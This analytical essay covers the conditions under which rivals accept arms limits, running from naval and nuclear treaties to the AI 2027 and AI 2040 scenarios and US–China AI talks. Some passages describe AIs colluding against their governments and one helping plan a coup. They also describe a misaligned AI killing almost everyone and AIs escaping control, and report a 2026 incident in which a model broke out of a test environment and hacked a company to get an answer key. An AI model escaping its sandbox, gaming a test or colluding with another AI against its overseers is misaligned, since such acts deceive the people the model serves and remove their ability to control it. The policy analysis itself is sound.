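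Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where civilian factories and conscripts made cheating easy and only inspectors could have caught it. The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspections might reveal that stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". British ministers also feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The ease of counting battleships, and the risks of inspection, explain why the Washington treaty covered battleships and needed no inspectors, but not why Japan accepted 60 per cent of the British or American tonnage.

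The INF Treaty is their best example of inspectors becoming acceptable. In the early 1980s the United States asked for the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. Then American officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in return. They nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it could have opened even a Kellogg's cereal plant to inspection. The CIA advised doing without on-site inspections.

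The United States later asked for permanent access to only one Soviet missile factory. The plant produced both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage without opening the missile's canister. This let inspectors tell the two missiles apart while learning little else about them.

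Soviet leaders had also changed their minds, though for reasons less related to engineering. In August 1986 Marshal Akhromeyev objected in the Politburo that inspectors in Europe would see how disorganised Soviet divisions were, but the politicians overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the old resistance to inspections had mostly been an attempt to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". The danger from inspectors thus depends partly on who is judging it, so the theory shares some of parity's vagueness. In this case, however, the documents show that leaders changed their assessment before they signed.

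The comparison between 1964 and 1972 is weaker. Coe and Vaynman argue that the missile freeze failed because it needed inspectors, and that SALT I succeeded because satellites had improved enough to verify it without them. They put less emphasis on the missile balance, but concede in a footnote that the freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so Washington already had some ability to monitor Soviet forces in 1964. By 1972 the satellites were better and the Soviet Union had caught up in launchers, and either change could have made the agreement possible.

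Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their cases are therefore important, but the calculation does not estimate how much of that spending safer inspections would have prevented.

### When the stronger side gives ground

Strong states seldom trade away their advantages to get a deal, though one might expect them to if parity mattered as much as its supporters believe. In the doctoral thesis *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) compared the balance before each of 29 agreements on non-nuclear forces in Europe since 1918 with the balance the agreement established. The stronger party accepted a loss of relative strength in only seven. The other 22 preserved the existing balance, whether equal or unequal, or turned a battle line into a buffer zone.

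He expected a stronger state to make concessions when it thought its region fairly peaceful, thought the military balance unstable, and had serious difficulty paying for its lead. To test this, he scored each agreement on all three conditions and compared the prediction with the terms. He treated cost as necessary but not sufficient. Britain in 1921 fits that part of the argument well, since it was still ahead in battleships but could not afford a race with America.

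Lippert's predictions failed in six cases. In three, the stronger side made concessions when he expected none, as Britain did in its 1935 naval agreement with Germany. He suggests these concessions seemed harmless because the stronger side kept its advantages in other kinds of force. In the other three, including the peace treaties after the First World War, he expected a concession but the stronger side made none.

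That is 23 right out of 29, only one more than somebody would have got by predicting "no change" every time. His conditions correctly identify four of the seven cases where there was a change, but they also wrongly predict a change in three others. The sample also includes terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, which had no real choice.

Bonin (2016), in *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, comes closest to a direct test of parity among nuclear rivals. He divides each pair's history since 1949 into periods according to who governed. He then uses qualitative comparative analysis, which sorts cases by the conditions present and looks for combinations that regularly lead to the same result. His conditions are the balance of forces, how hostile the two states are, and how far they agree about what nuclear weapons are for. He assesses that agreement by comparing their policies on using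 nuclear weapons first and how flexible their doctrines are.

Bonin finds that the balance of forces matters in combination with the other two. India and Pakistan may be an example. They have roughly equal nuclear forces and good economic reasons to stop racing, yet they have agreed on little beyond confidence-building measures. The United States and China are far apart in both forces and doctrine, since China promises never to use nuclear weapons first and the United States does not. If Bonin is right, a larger Chinese arsenal would remove only one of the obstacles to a treaty.

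Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, the source of the count of 225 agreements, links arms control to domestic political change, which can make each government less sure of its adversary's aims and more interested in an agreement that would reveal them. It also examines why only some agreements provide for verification. Gorbachev's rise fits this account very well, and the Washington conference opened only eight months after Harding became president. SALT I fits less well, because Brezhnev had already led his party for nearly eight years. Leaders also change often enough that a historian can find a recent arrival near almost any treaty. Reagan took office in 1981 and Andropov in 1982, but the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in 1983.

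### Why the cases cannot settle the question

Seven of the nine cases in the table come from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, so the table provides fewer than nine independent tests. Several are stages of one long negotiation, in which each agreement shaped the next. For example, Congress demanded equal numbers in SALT II because it disliked the unequal ones in SALT I. The table effectively covers three rivalries, all involving the United States, which also made the first formal offer in most of the cases. The record is therefore mainly evidence of how other governments respond to American proposals, and much weaker evidence of how Washington would respond to a proposal from a rival that was clearly ahead.

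Historians also know more about treaties than about failures. A treaty leaves a text, a ratification debate and memoirs, while two rivals who never discuss limits may leave no record. This can create a false pattern. If eight out of ten arms treaties were between equals, and so were eight out of ten pairs of rivals without treaties, parity would have no correlation with agreement. But someone who looked only at the treaties would think parity mattered a great deal. Lippert's sample contains only signed agreements, so it can show what terms states accept but not what brings them to sign. Coe and Vaynman do better because they compare failed and successful talks about the same weapons.

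Even that comparison is hard to interpret when many things change at once. Between the failure of the INF talks in 1983 and the treaty of 1987, American missiles arrived in Europe, Gorbachev came to power after the deaths of Andropov and Chernenko, Soviet growth slowed, oil prices fell, and American engineers worked out how to inspect a factory safely. We cannot tell from one failure and one success which of these changes mattered, or whether the treaty needed all of them.

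Private statements made before a treaty can help show motive, because the speaker could not yet know what he would have to justify. Kato Tomosaburo's admission in 1919 and Gorbachev's warning to the Politburo before Reykjavik are better evidence of motive than counts of ships or missiles. But both men were trying to win support for a policy, so they had reason to make the alternative sound bad.

The fairest way to test whether parity leads rivals to accept arms limits is to choose the measure of parity before anyone knows the outcome. Among these cases, that is still possible only for China. A researcher could predict now that Beijing will accept limits when it has 1,550 warheads, or only when it matches the American stockpile.

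## AI 2027: the side with less compute asks for a treaty and is refused

China trails the United States in nuclear weapons but is gaining. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by forecasters, describes an AI race month by month from mid-2025 to 2030, in which China trails and falls further behind. China has about a tenth of the world's compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) used to train and run AI. The United States repeatedly turns down China's requests for limits.

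Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. His co-authors were Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, and the writer Scott Alexander. They started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and scrapped many drafts. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2027* has two endings, which split in October 2027 after OpenBrain, the fictional leading American company, finds signs that its best model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A committee of officials and executives votes 6–4 to keep using the model in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending.

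The AI 2027 team has revised its dates several times. Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that 2027 was close to the year the team thought most likely for AI to take off. But Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as good as top experts at almost every mental task, was already 2028 when the story was published, and it later slipped to about 2030. In April 2026 the team moved its AGI forecasts about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also gives new medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland for the full automation of coding, which happens in March 2027 in the story. By August 2026 AI Futures Project judged that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace. Its forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, so they leave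 out any delay that a treaty might cause.

### Why compute matters so much

AI improves through more compute and better algorithms. As long as humans invent the algorithms, a country with fewer chips can narrow the gap with better researchers. In the story, AIs take over this work during 2027, and good researchers are no longer scarce. The AIs still need chips to test their ideas, so compute determines how fast each country progresses.

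AI Futures Project quantified this in a reply to critics who thought the story underrated China. It estimated that a thousandfold increase in researchers, each as good as the best human, would make progress only 25 times faster. By comparison, a two- to fourfold advantage in human talent, which the project grants China for the sake of argument, would hardly matter.

In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal a finished model in February 2027. The theft helps cut China's lag from about six months in mid-2026 to two months by August 2027. American security then improves, so China has to train its own models. Stealing a model narrows the gap once, but compute determines how the gap changes over time.

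### August 2027: the first approach

By August 2027 American companies have 70 per cent of the world's compute and China has 10 per cent, a ratio of seven to one. The ratio between the leading projects is only about two to one, because OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's compute and almost all of China's share goes to a single national project, DeepCent.

OpenBrain's AIs speed up its research by a factor of 25, while DeepCent's speed up its own by a factor of ten. Washington has just tightened its export controls on advanced chips and has caught China's last spy in OpenBrain. Both governments can see that the gap will probably widen.

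In AI 2027, some Chinese officials want to try another theft, while others want to move against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips. China also asks American diplomats whether they would consider an arms control treaty. Washington has studied the idea, and its diplomats think that large data centres would be hard to hide, but the administration would rather extend its lead. The overtures "lead nowhere", and AI 2027 gives them only one sentence.

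### December 2027: equal models, unequal compute

In the slowdown ending, the United States gives up its lead for safety. OpenBrain shuts down the suspect model, which made research 70 times faster, and builds a more transparent one that makes it only 20 times faster. To make up for this, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to close the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. That raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent.

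By December the two countries' models are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent. China fears it will soon be unable to catch up. It wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a merged international project and an inspection agency, but agree on none of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues blame politics more than technology. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the available monitoring devices to keep the other honest.

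The two countries' models are equally capable now, which should favour a treaty if rivals accept limits at parity, but the trend favours the United States. The United States is therefore in the position of state A in the earlier worked example, which refuses an equal split because it expects a race to end at 70 to 30. A freeze, the simplest treaty, would also be an equal split here, so it fails for the same reason. Both countries would do better with a treaty that reflected the trend than by racing, but none of the options the diplomats discuss would set an unequal division.

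The United States would accept an equal freeze only if it expected racing to be very dangerous. Many people in the story think it would be, because a misaligned AI could escape human control, but the president's advisers disagree about that danger. The danger seems to shrink in January 2028, when OpenBrain produces a model it believes is aligned, and this progress on safety makes racing more attractive.

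### February 2028: "We win, they lose"

Two months later, the extra compute has put the United States slightly ahead again. Its AIs make research 200 times faster, while China's make it 150 times faster, and American cyberattacks are also slowing China's progress by 40 per cent. OpenBrain's newest model gives the president three strategies: hold back and let China overtake, race for a decisive advantage, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants.

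The US president chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". China has made vague threats of war, but he hopes it is bluffing. If it does fight, he expects to have time to make a deal before the war turns nuclear.

### July 2028: the AIs divide the gains

At a summit in June, American diplomats warn that China's new model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned. They say they could prove it with access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and decline to give it.

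In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts its American counterpart, Safer-4. It admits that it does not care about China and asks what it would get for betraying the country. The two AIs divide the rights to resources in space according to power. Safer-4 gets most of them because it and the United States are stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to help overthrow the Chinese government for a few extra per cent. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while Beijing sees only a decoy peace treaty that appears to give both countries nearly all they want.

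The secret bargain is a ratio treaty, like the Washington Naval Treaty. The United States is further ahead than it was in December, so parity cannot explain why a deal is now possible, but better enforcement can. The AIs design a successor, Consensus-1, that must uphold the treaty whatever anyone later orders, and they design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries replace their old chips at the same rate, so neither would gain by backing out halfway. Each could still hide some chips, but by then most of its own computers would be running Consensus-1, which would work to expose the violation.

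This part of the story fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that unequal states can agree if each can safely check on the other. Its weakness is that both governments must trust AIs to design the checks. China's government does so and is overthrown in a coup in 2030.

In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain by November 2027, and Chinese researchers have convinced their leader that the AIs may be misaligned. He offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the American president that he has no reason to stop when he is winning, and he agrees and refuses the offer. The two countries make peace in 2029 as they do in the other ending, by replacing their AIs with a jointly designed one. But this time the American AI is misaligned too, so the treaty is a compromise between two AIs that care about neither country. The jointly designed AI kills almost everyone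 in 2030.

### Who asks, and who refuses

Throughout the story, each new sign that compute will widen the gap makes China keener to ask for a treaty and gives the United States less reason to agree to one. AI 2027 treats China's motive as obvious, saying that its fear of losing gives it "a natural interest" in arms control.

The historical record suggests that the trend matters. Britain after 1918 and Gorbachev in the 1980s sought limits because they feared falling behind, while the United States refused limits on MIRVs in 1972 because it was confident in its lead.

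But weaker powers seldom proposed arms limits first. Japan waited for another country to propose a halt to battleship building, and the United States made most of the formal offers, often while it was ahead. China might likewise want a treaty as much as AI 2027 predicts and still wait for Washington to suggest one, to avoid looking eager.

The American refusals are harder to match to a historical case. In 1921 and 1972 American presidents traded away weapons partly because Congress might not pay for them. In *AI 2027* companies have already bought the chips, and the president can pool them without a vote. Congress issues subpoenas, but *AI 2027* depicts it as too slow and divided to stop the project. The public mostly supports negotiating with China, but the president ignores public opinion. A president with so few domestic limits has more reason to race than Harding or Nixon did.

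The refusal of November 2027 has the weakest precedent. When Gorbachev began making large concessions, Reagan and Bush accepted them and pressed for more. The president in the story rejects an offer that *AI 2027* calls unprecedented, though it never describes the terms. *AI 2027* explains the refusal by how much the United States could gain. Superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at everything, might let the United States bring down the Chinese government, whereas a nuclear lead in 1987 could not have protected Americans from Soviet retaliation. If American officials believed this, no ordinary concession would satisfy them. They could still ask for control of most of China's compute, or for inspectors in its data centres, but the story does not show them doing so.

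The scenario is evidence of what a few forecasters found plausible in 2025. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a good ending with a longer slowdown, but had trouble writing a realistic one because the geopolitical assumptions were so hard to make. They have since published a scenario of what they think should happen, in which the United States and China reach a verified deal, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes.

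A variant set in the same world shows that being behind is not enough to make a country ask for a treaty. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, the White House shuts down its most capable model for fear that it is misaligned, and for the first time seriously considers a joint pause with China. It then discovers that China has overtaken the United States. The United States still has far more compute, so it pools its chips and races to catch up. Because it expects to gain, it behaves like the Soviet Union in 1964.

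### Would China see it this way?

China may not think it is in this race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted move to pool compute. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine, and want it to spread through the economy. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) likewise told a US congressional committee that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. A government that thinks this way has little reason to fear that a rival's lead of a few months will be decisive, so it has little reason to plead for a pause.

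AI 2027 predicted, in a chapter called "China Wakes Up", that Chinese leaders would change their minds about AI by mid-2026. AI Futures Project conceded that August that this did not seem to have happened, although its estimates of China's compute share and of the lag between the two countries' models still looked about right. The missed prediction damages the story's timetable more than its logic, because China asks for a treaty only after AIs have visibly taken over AI research. Chinese leaders might change their minds quickly at that point. But in the story China has by then spent a year gathering its chips into one project, and if it started late, it would have less to offer in exchange for American restraint.

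China might also prefer to catch up. AI Futures Project accepts that China will be in a strong position if AI does not take off until the 2030s. China has more energy to spare, and the group thinks it could make large numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls poorly. With strict enforcement, this could take until the late 2030s.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since revised their AI 2027 forecasts in ways that strengthen this objection. Kokotajlo's date for automated coding, mid-2028, still falls within China's expected chip shortage. Lifland's, mid-2030, is close to when the shortage might ease. A Chinese leader who believed the later date and expected weak enforcement would have good reason to wait, as Soviet leaders did in the 1960s. Lifland also told AXRP that he now expects a closer contest among American companies than the story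 shows. If those companies kept their chips divided, China's pooled project would face a much smaller gap than five to one.

China might also ask for a pause because it is confident that it can cheat in secret. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect both countries to keep a few hidden data centres under any treaty. They argue that this would matter little at first, because a cluster with 5 per cent of a country's former compute could do research at only about 5 per cent of the former speed. If the treaty let large, monitored data centres keep working, the hidden ones could never compete with them. A complete shutdown would be easier to check, since inspectors would only have to see that the chips were off, but the hidden clusters would then be the only ones still making progress. Over time the side that was better at smuggling and spying would gain the lead, so Washington would have grounds to suspect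 China of wanting a pause for this reason.

Finally, China could threaten war instead of asking for talks. In the story, both governments consider force from August 2027, when the Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese data centres and Chinese hawks think about moving against Taiwan. Kato and Gorbachev could not have destroyed the source of America's advantage without starting a war they expected to lose, but China might think it could, because so many American chips come from Taiwan, near its coast.

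A believable threat makes racing riskier for the United States, and a high enough risk would make even an equal freeze acceptable to it. Making threats is therefore compatible with seeking a treaty. But the threat weakens as the race goes on. An attack on Taiwan would cut off new chips and leave the existing ones running, so by December 2027, when OpenBrain already has five times DeepCent's compute, it might come too late to close the gap. If Chinese leaders expected this, they would have a reason to act earlier, before they had exhausted the chances for a treaty.

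## AI 2040: the side with more compute proposes the treaty

In *AI 2027* the United States is ahead and refuses every Chinese request for limits. On 9 July 2026 the same team published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States is still ahead but proposes the limits itself. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project says it chose the name Plan A "because it's a recommendation, not a prediction". In the new scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

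Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good decisions because the authors decided it would. Other countries behave as they naturally would and try to thwart America when that suits them. The American offer is therefore an assumption, while the authors try to justify China's acceptance as a forecast.

### Long odds

Nobody on the team thinks Plan A is likely. Five of the six authors estimated the odds of each American policy in a supplement to the scenario, "Comparing Possible Plans". Their estimates for Plan A range from 3 to 15 per cent, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Kokotajlo gave a range of 5 to 20 per cent from memory in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in late July.

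| American policy from 2029 | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage Chinese AI to gain time for safety work | 50% | 8–15% |
| Regulate at home, with measures such as export controls | 45% | 8–25% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

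The middle column contains Eli Lifland's own estimates. He has little confidence in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is much better than the other four.

A signed treaty might not last either. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites AI 2040's estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the treaty would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The battleship ratio agreed in 1922 lasted longer than that. Alexander points to the end of New START and of the nuclear deal with Iran as reasons to finish the work on AI safety within a decade or two.

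### Why the leading side makes an offer

By 2029 in the story, the United States has better models than China, and its greater compute will widen that lead. But the US government cannot slow its companies without letting China catch up, and after several AI scares it decides it has lost control of events. The president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes that the two countries regulate AI together.

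Kokotajlo offers three reasons why an American official might agree, and thinks any one of them could be enough. The first is that AIs might escape human control, which he considers more likely than not under present conditions. The second is that whoever commands a superintelligence, whether a president or a chief executive, could end American democracy. Even someone who wants to be dictator can't be sure of winning the struggle for power. The third is that other countries, expecting to lose all their power, might start a war.

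He sees the nuclear treaties as a partial precedent, because the leading power restrained itself there too. But nuclear weapons are far less dangerous to their owner than AI is. Nixon had no reason to fear that American missiles would launch themselves at Washington, or that a president could use them to win a domestic power struggle. Hughes also seemed to be in a strong position when he made his 1921 offer, but he gave up ships that Congress might never have paid for, whereas the president in *AI 2040* gives up a research lead that American companies already have.

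### Why China might accept a tie

Chinese leaders in the story have been worrying about unemployment, social disorder and uncontrolled superintelligence. They also fear what the United States would do to them if it got superintelligence first. Alexander writes that an "enforced tie" would favour China because China is losing. The treaty stops the leading side from using its lead and lets the other catch up, so it creates the parity that Morriss thought had to exist beforehand.

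Kokotajlo is more cautious about China's real leaders. He thinks they probably don't take loss of control seriously and believe time is on their side, and that they won't want a deal while they hold both views. Either view could change. More incidents might alarm them, like the one in 2026 when an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. Or they might conclude they cannot catch up before superintelligence arrives.

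There is some evidence of Chinese concern about the risks. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that a co-founder of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's. This is stronger evidence of concern among Chinese researchers than among the Communist Party's leaders.

China may also never see itself as losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and lists many technologies in which China is ahead, including batteries, power plants and industrial robots. To accept the treaty, a confident, rising country would have to decide within a few years that only one of the most invasive agreements in history could save it. One of the scenario's authors replied that in general "the party falling behind will have more reason to want a deal", so the United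 States would have more reason to want one if China did catch up.

This answer is based almost entirely on fear of decline. It explains why one side would want a treaty at any given time, but the side that is ahead needs another motive.

### What each side gives up

The first step is to count the chips. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips declare them first. Within a year the count covers every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute. American and Chinese inspectors visit data centres in each other's countries, and by the end of 2029 each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent. Companies stop training new models during that year but can keep running existing ones, while technicians fit devices that would reveal any new training.

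In AI 2040, AI companies publish nearly all their research from 2030, which gives China the American methods and ends America's lead in algorithms. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession. In return, the agreement locks in some of America's advantage in compute.

Both countries also accept the same ceiling on how capable their AIs may be, and they raise it at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they hold it at the level of the best human experts until researchers know how to make smarter AIs safe.

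Equal models would not keep the countries equal, because AI also speeds up economic growth. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. After ten years, the American economy is about nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start. The treaty therefore confines growth that depends on AI to special zones that all parties monitor.

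Under Plan A, both countries open their data centres and stop training at the same time, whereas the Baruch Plan would have sent inspectors into the Soviet Union while the United States kept its bombs.

Alexander puts the share of chips that would stay hidden at 1.5 per cent, and reports the team's estimate that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big companies to do it in a few months, which is a reason to fear the race as well as cheating.

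### The price of a tie

The earlier worked example shows what an American president would have to believe to accept a tie. State A expects the race to end 70 to 30 in its favor and expects to lose 5 points by racing, so racing is worth 65 points to it. A 50 to 50 tie would leave it 15 points worse off. A will accept the tie only if it thinks that the race's dangers would make it lose at least 15 more points and that the treaty would remove those dangers.

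State B does not need to fear AI to accept an equal split, because racing is worth 25 to it and the tie is worth 50. It would refuse only if it expected to finish the race with more than 55.

Suppose an AI takeover would leave A with nothing and the treaty carries no such risk. A should then give up its 15 points and accept the tie if it thinks racing carries at least a 23 per cent risk of takeover, since a 77 per cent chance of 65 points is worth about 50. But Lifland thinks there would be a 28 per cent chance of takeover even under Plan A. That would make the tie worth only 36 points to A, so A should accept it only if it puts the risk from racing at 45 per cent or more.

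If the risk from a race at nearly full speed is 75 per cent, as Lifland estimates, racing is worth about 16 points, far less than the tie. An adviser who thinks the risk is 10 per cent, and that the treaty would remove it entirely, should still prefer to race, by 58.5 points to 50. Two advisers who disagreed this much about the risk could agree about everything China can do and still give the president opposite advice.

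The tie can be harder to accept if the treaty might collapse. The table below leaves out any risk of takeover while the treaty lasts. In the last two rows, A puts the chance of collapse at 48 per cent and expects a new race to be as costly and dangerous as the old one.

| What A expects from the treaty | Smallest danger cost at which A accepts |
|---|---|
| 50 to 50, certain to last | 15 |
| 60 to 40, certain to last | 5 |
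| 50 to 50, may collapse into a race that ends 70 to 30 | 15 |
| 50 to 50, may collapse into a race that ends 50 to 50 | about 33.5 |

In the third row, A risks nothing by trying the treaty, because if it collapses A is back where it would have been without it. In the fourth, B has used the treaty to catch up, and A has lost its lead for good. For this kind of reason, AI 2040 proposes making progress reversible by destroying any data centres built under the treaty if it breaks down. But Chinese engineers would still know the American algorithms they had learned, so the United States would probably end up somewhere between these two rows. The second row shows why keeping an advantage in chips matters. If that advantage makes the deal worth 60 points to A instead of 50, a much smaller fear of falling behind is enough for A to accept it.

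Plan A therefore depends on how dangerous the leading side thinks AI is. Kokotajlo has no strong view about which government would be harder to persuade, but guesses it would be the American one. He says Americans are more likely to take loss of control seriously, but because they are ahead, they are also more likely to think things are going fine.

He does think governments can change their minds quickly. The Trump administration opposed almost all AI regulation, then used export controls to stop Anthropic from deploying its Claude model over fears of misuse. His team has also run about 100 war games, most of them starting from *AI 2027* or a version of it. In a fair number, the players for the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres, often after an AI had escaped, and usually too late. The games are some evidence that an obvious disaster could persuade even a leading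 side to stop, but they are weak evidence about real governments because most of them started from the team's own scenario.

### Terms that attract Beijing and repel Washington

Friedman argues that AI 2040 confuses a shared interest with a workable bargain. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the treaty instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better monitoring can't solve this, because the dispute is over who gets what.

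Halting dangerous AI advances altogether would raise a similar problem, because the United States would have to stop while it was ahead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that a coalition led by the United States and China impose such a halt by limiting the scale of AI training and restricting dangerous research, while keeping today's safe applications available.

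Kokotajlo replies that the exact terms are negotiable, and that anyone who finds the plan too generous to China can ask for something in return, such as a larger advantage in compute. He also thinks China is probably stealing the algorithms already, so publishing them would give away less than it seems. If he is right, the offer to publish them is also worth less to China.

Friedman overstates his dilemma. In the worked example, both sides would rather accept any division that gives A between 65 and 75 points than race, even if neither fears AI. Keeping to an unequal division may be harder than agreeing to one. If a slightly better AI can quickly build a much better one, a small lead in capability won't stay small. It may be more practical to equalise the models and let the United States keep its advantage in chips, roughly as Plan A does.

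Friedman is more persuasive about domestic politics. Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an arrangement that exposes military research and limits the Party. In the United States, companies own the data centres, courts would hear their objections, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. He adds that, by the team's own assessment, much of the core verification work has not started or is behind schedule.

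AI 2040 takes the inspection problem seriously. In its sketches of the alternatives to Plan A, talks fail because China insists on verifying American compliance and the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. This is the obstacle Coe and Vaynman describe, and in Plan A the president simply overcomes it.

Friedman would start with limited inspections and narrow obligations. Two months before *AI 2040* appeared, the Carnegie Endowment likewise wanted talks only about the most extreme risks, and called a grand bargain with China "neither realistic nor desirable".

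### No way to settle disputes

The agreement lets each government see what the other is doing but has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In the story's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AIs that keep learning while they work, which alarms American regulators but not Chinese ones. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban in both countries.

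If the United States and China had failed to agree, the last resort would have been what *AI 2040* calls mutually assured compute destruction. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each could seize or destroy the other's without attacking its home territory. Alternatively, each country's chips could stop working unless its rival kept sending a code. *Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Governments would want to know how they would settle disagreements before giving a rival the power to cripple their economies.

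The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether a training method is dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might destroy everyone's chips simply to get ahead. Friedman adds that such exposed data centres would tempt each side to strike first in a crisis. By contrast, the United States could leave the ABM Treaty by giving six months' notice, without destroying anything.

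The author who answered the review said the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author also argued that, even without one, transparency and a shared threat would improve on the present situation. That may be true once the treaty is signed, but the objection is mainly that governments would hesitate to sign it.

### Making the next race faster

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, worries about the chips that both countries would keep building under the treaty. If the treaty collapsed, they could use all those chips to race, and AI would progress much faster than if they had never signed. They also could not rely on the threat to destroy the chips, because both economies would by then depend on them so heavily that the governments might not dare to carry it out. Davidson suggests the opposite arrangement, in which the treaty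 restricts new computing power and lets software improve.

Another problem for Washington is that China would start the new race stronger, with American algorithms and several more years' worth of chips.

Kokotajlo calls Davidson's version reasonable and says he would be very happy with it. He prefers his own because countries can destroy data centres but cannot uninvent an algorithm, and because safer methods may need much more computing power. He also wants destroying data centres to be so costly that governments would consider it only when they were truly frightened.

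Davidson's version would also change the bargain, because a ban on new data centres would preserve America's lead in compute, much as Johnson's proposed freeze in 1964 would have preserved its lead in missiles. Washington should find that easier to accept, but China would have the same reason to refuse that Moscow had.

### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to do the same. Richard Ngo, another critic, had argued that domestic issues might drive AI policy more than the race with China. Kokotajlo thinks the story conceded too much to the Washington view that America can't regulate AI until China does, when many American voters already want strict rules.

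One possible rule would make companies use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training. He guesses that research and training now take about half, and that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. China would catch up only a little, because it copies so many American ideas that slowing the United States would slow China too. He thinks China would also take an American proposal more seriously if Washington had already made some of the sacrifices. Waiting for a treaty is also risky, because the deal in *AI 2040* comes in 2029 and he sees an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. According to Hamamoto, the team published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August.

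In the worked example, a slowdown at home also makes a tie easier for A to accept. If the slowdown cut A's expected result from 70 points to 60, racing would be worth 55 to A, and dangers worth only 5 points would make A prefer a tie. B would still prefer the tie because racing would be worth only 35 to it. But if A slowed down so much that B expected to finish with more than 55 points, B would do better to keep racing.

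## The compute gap and the US–China talks on AI

By the autumn of 2026, American companies could use about ten times as much AI compute as Chinese companies. In *AI 2027*, Chinese diplomats start asking about arms control when the ratio is seven to one. The real governments also began talks on AI that September, but it was an American official who proposed the most concrete part of what they agreed on. Chinese leaders called for common rules without suggesting a cap. Neither government accepted any limit on what its companies may build.

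### Ten to one, or eight months

Fist, Khan and colleagues give the ten-to-one estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the blog Noahpinion from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They put the gap in chip production much higher, at 50 or even 100 to one, but think China's best models are only about eight months behind.

Other estimates of how the two countries' models compare are vaguer. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary and lead negotiator on AI, said in October that Chinese models were "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In May, *2028* (2026), a policy essay by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put the American lead at several months or more.

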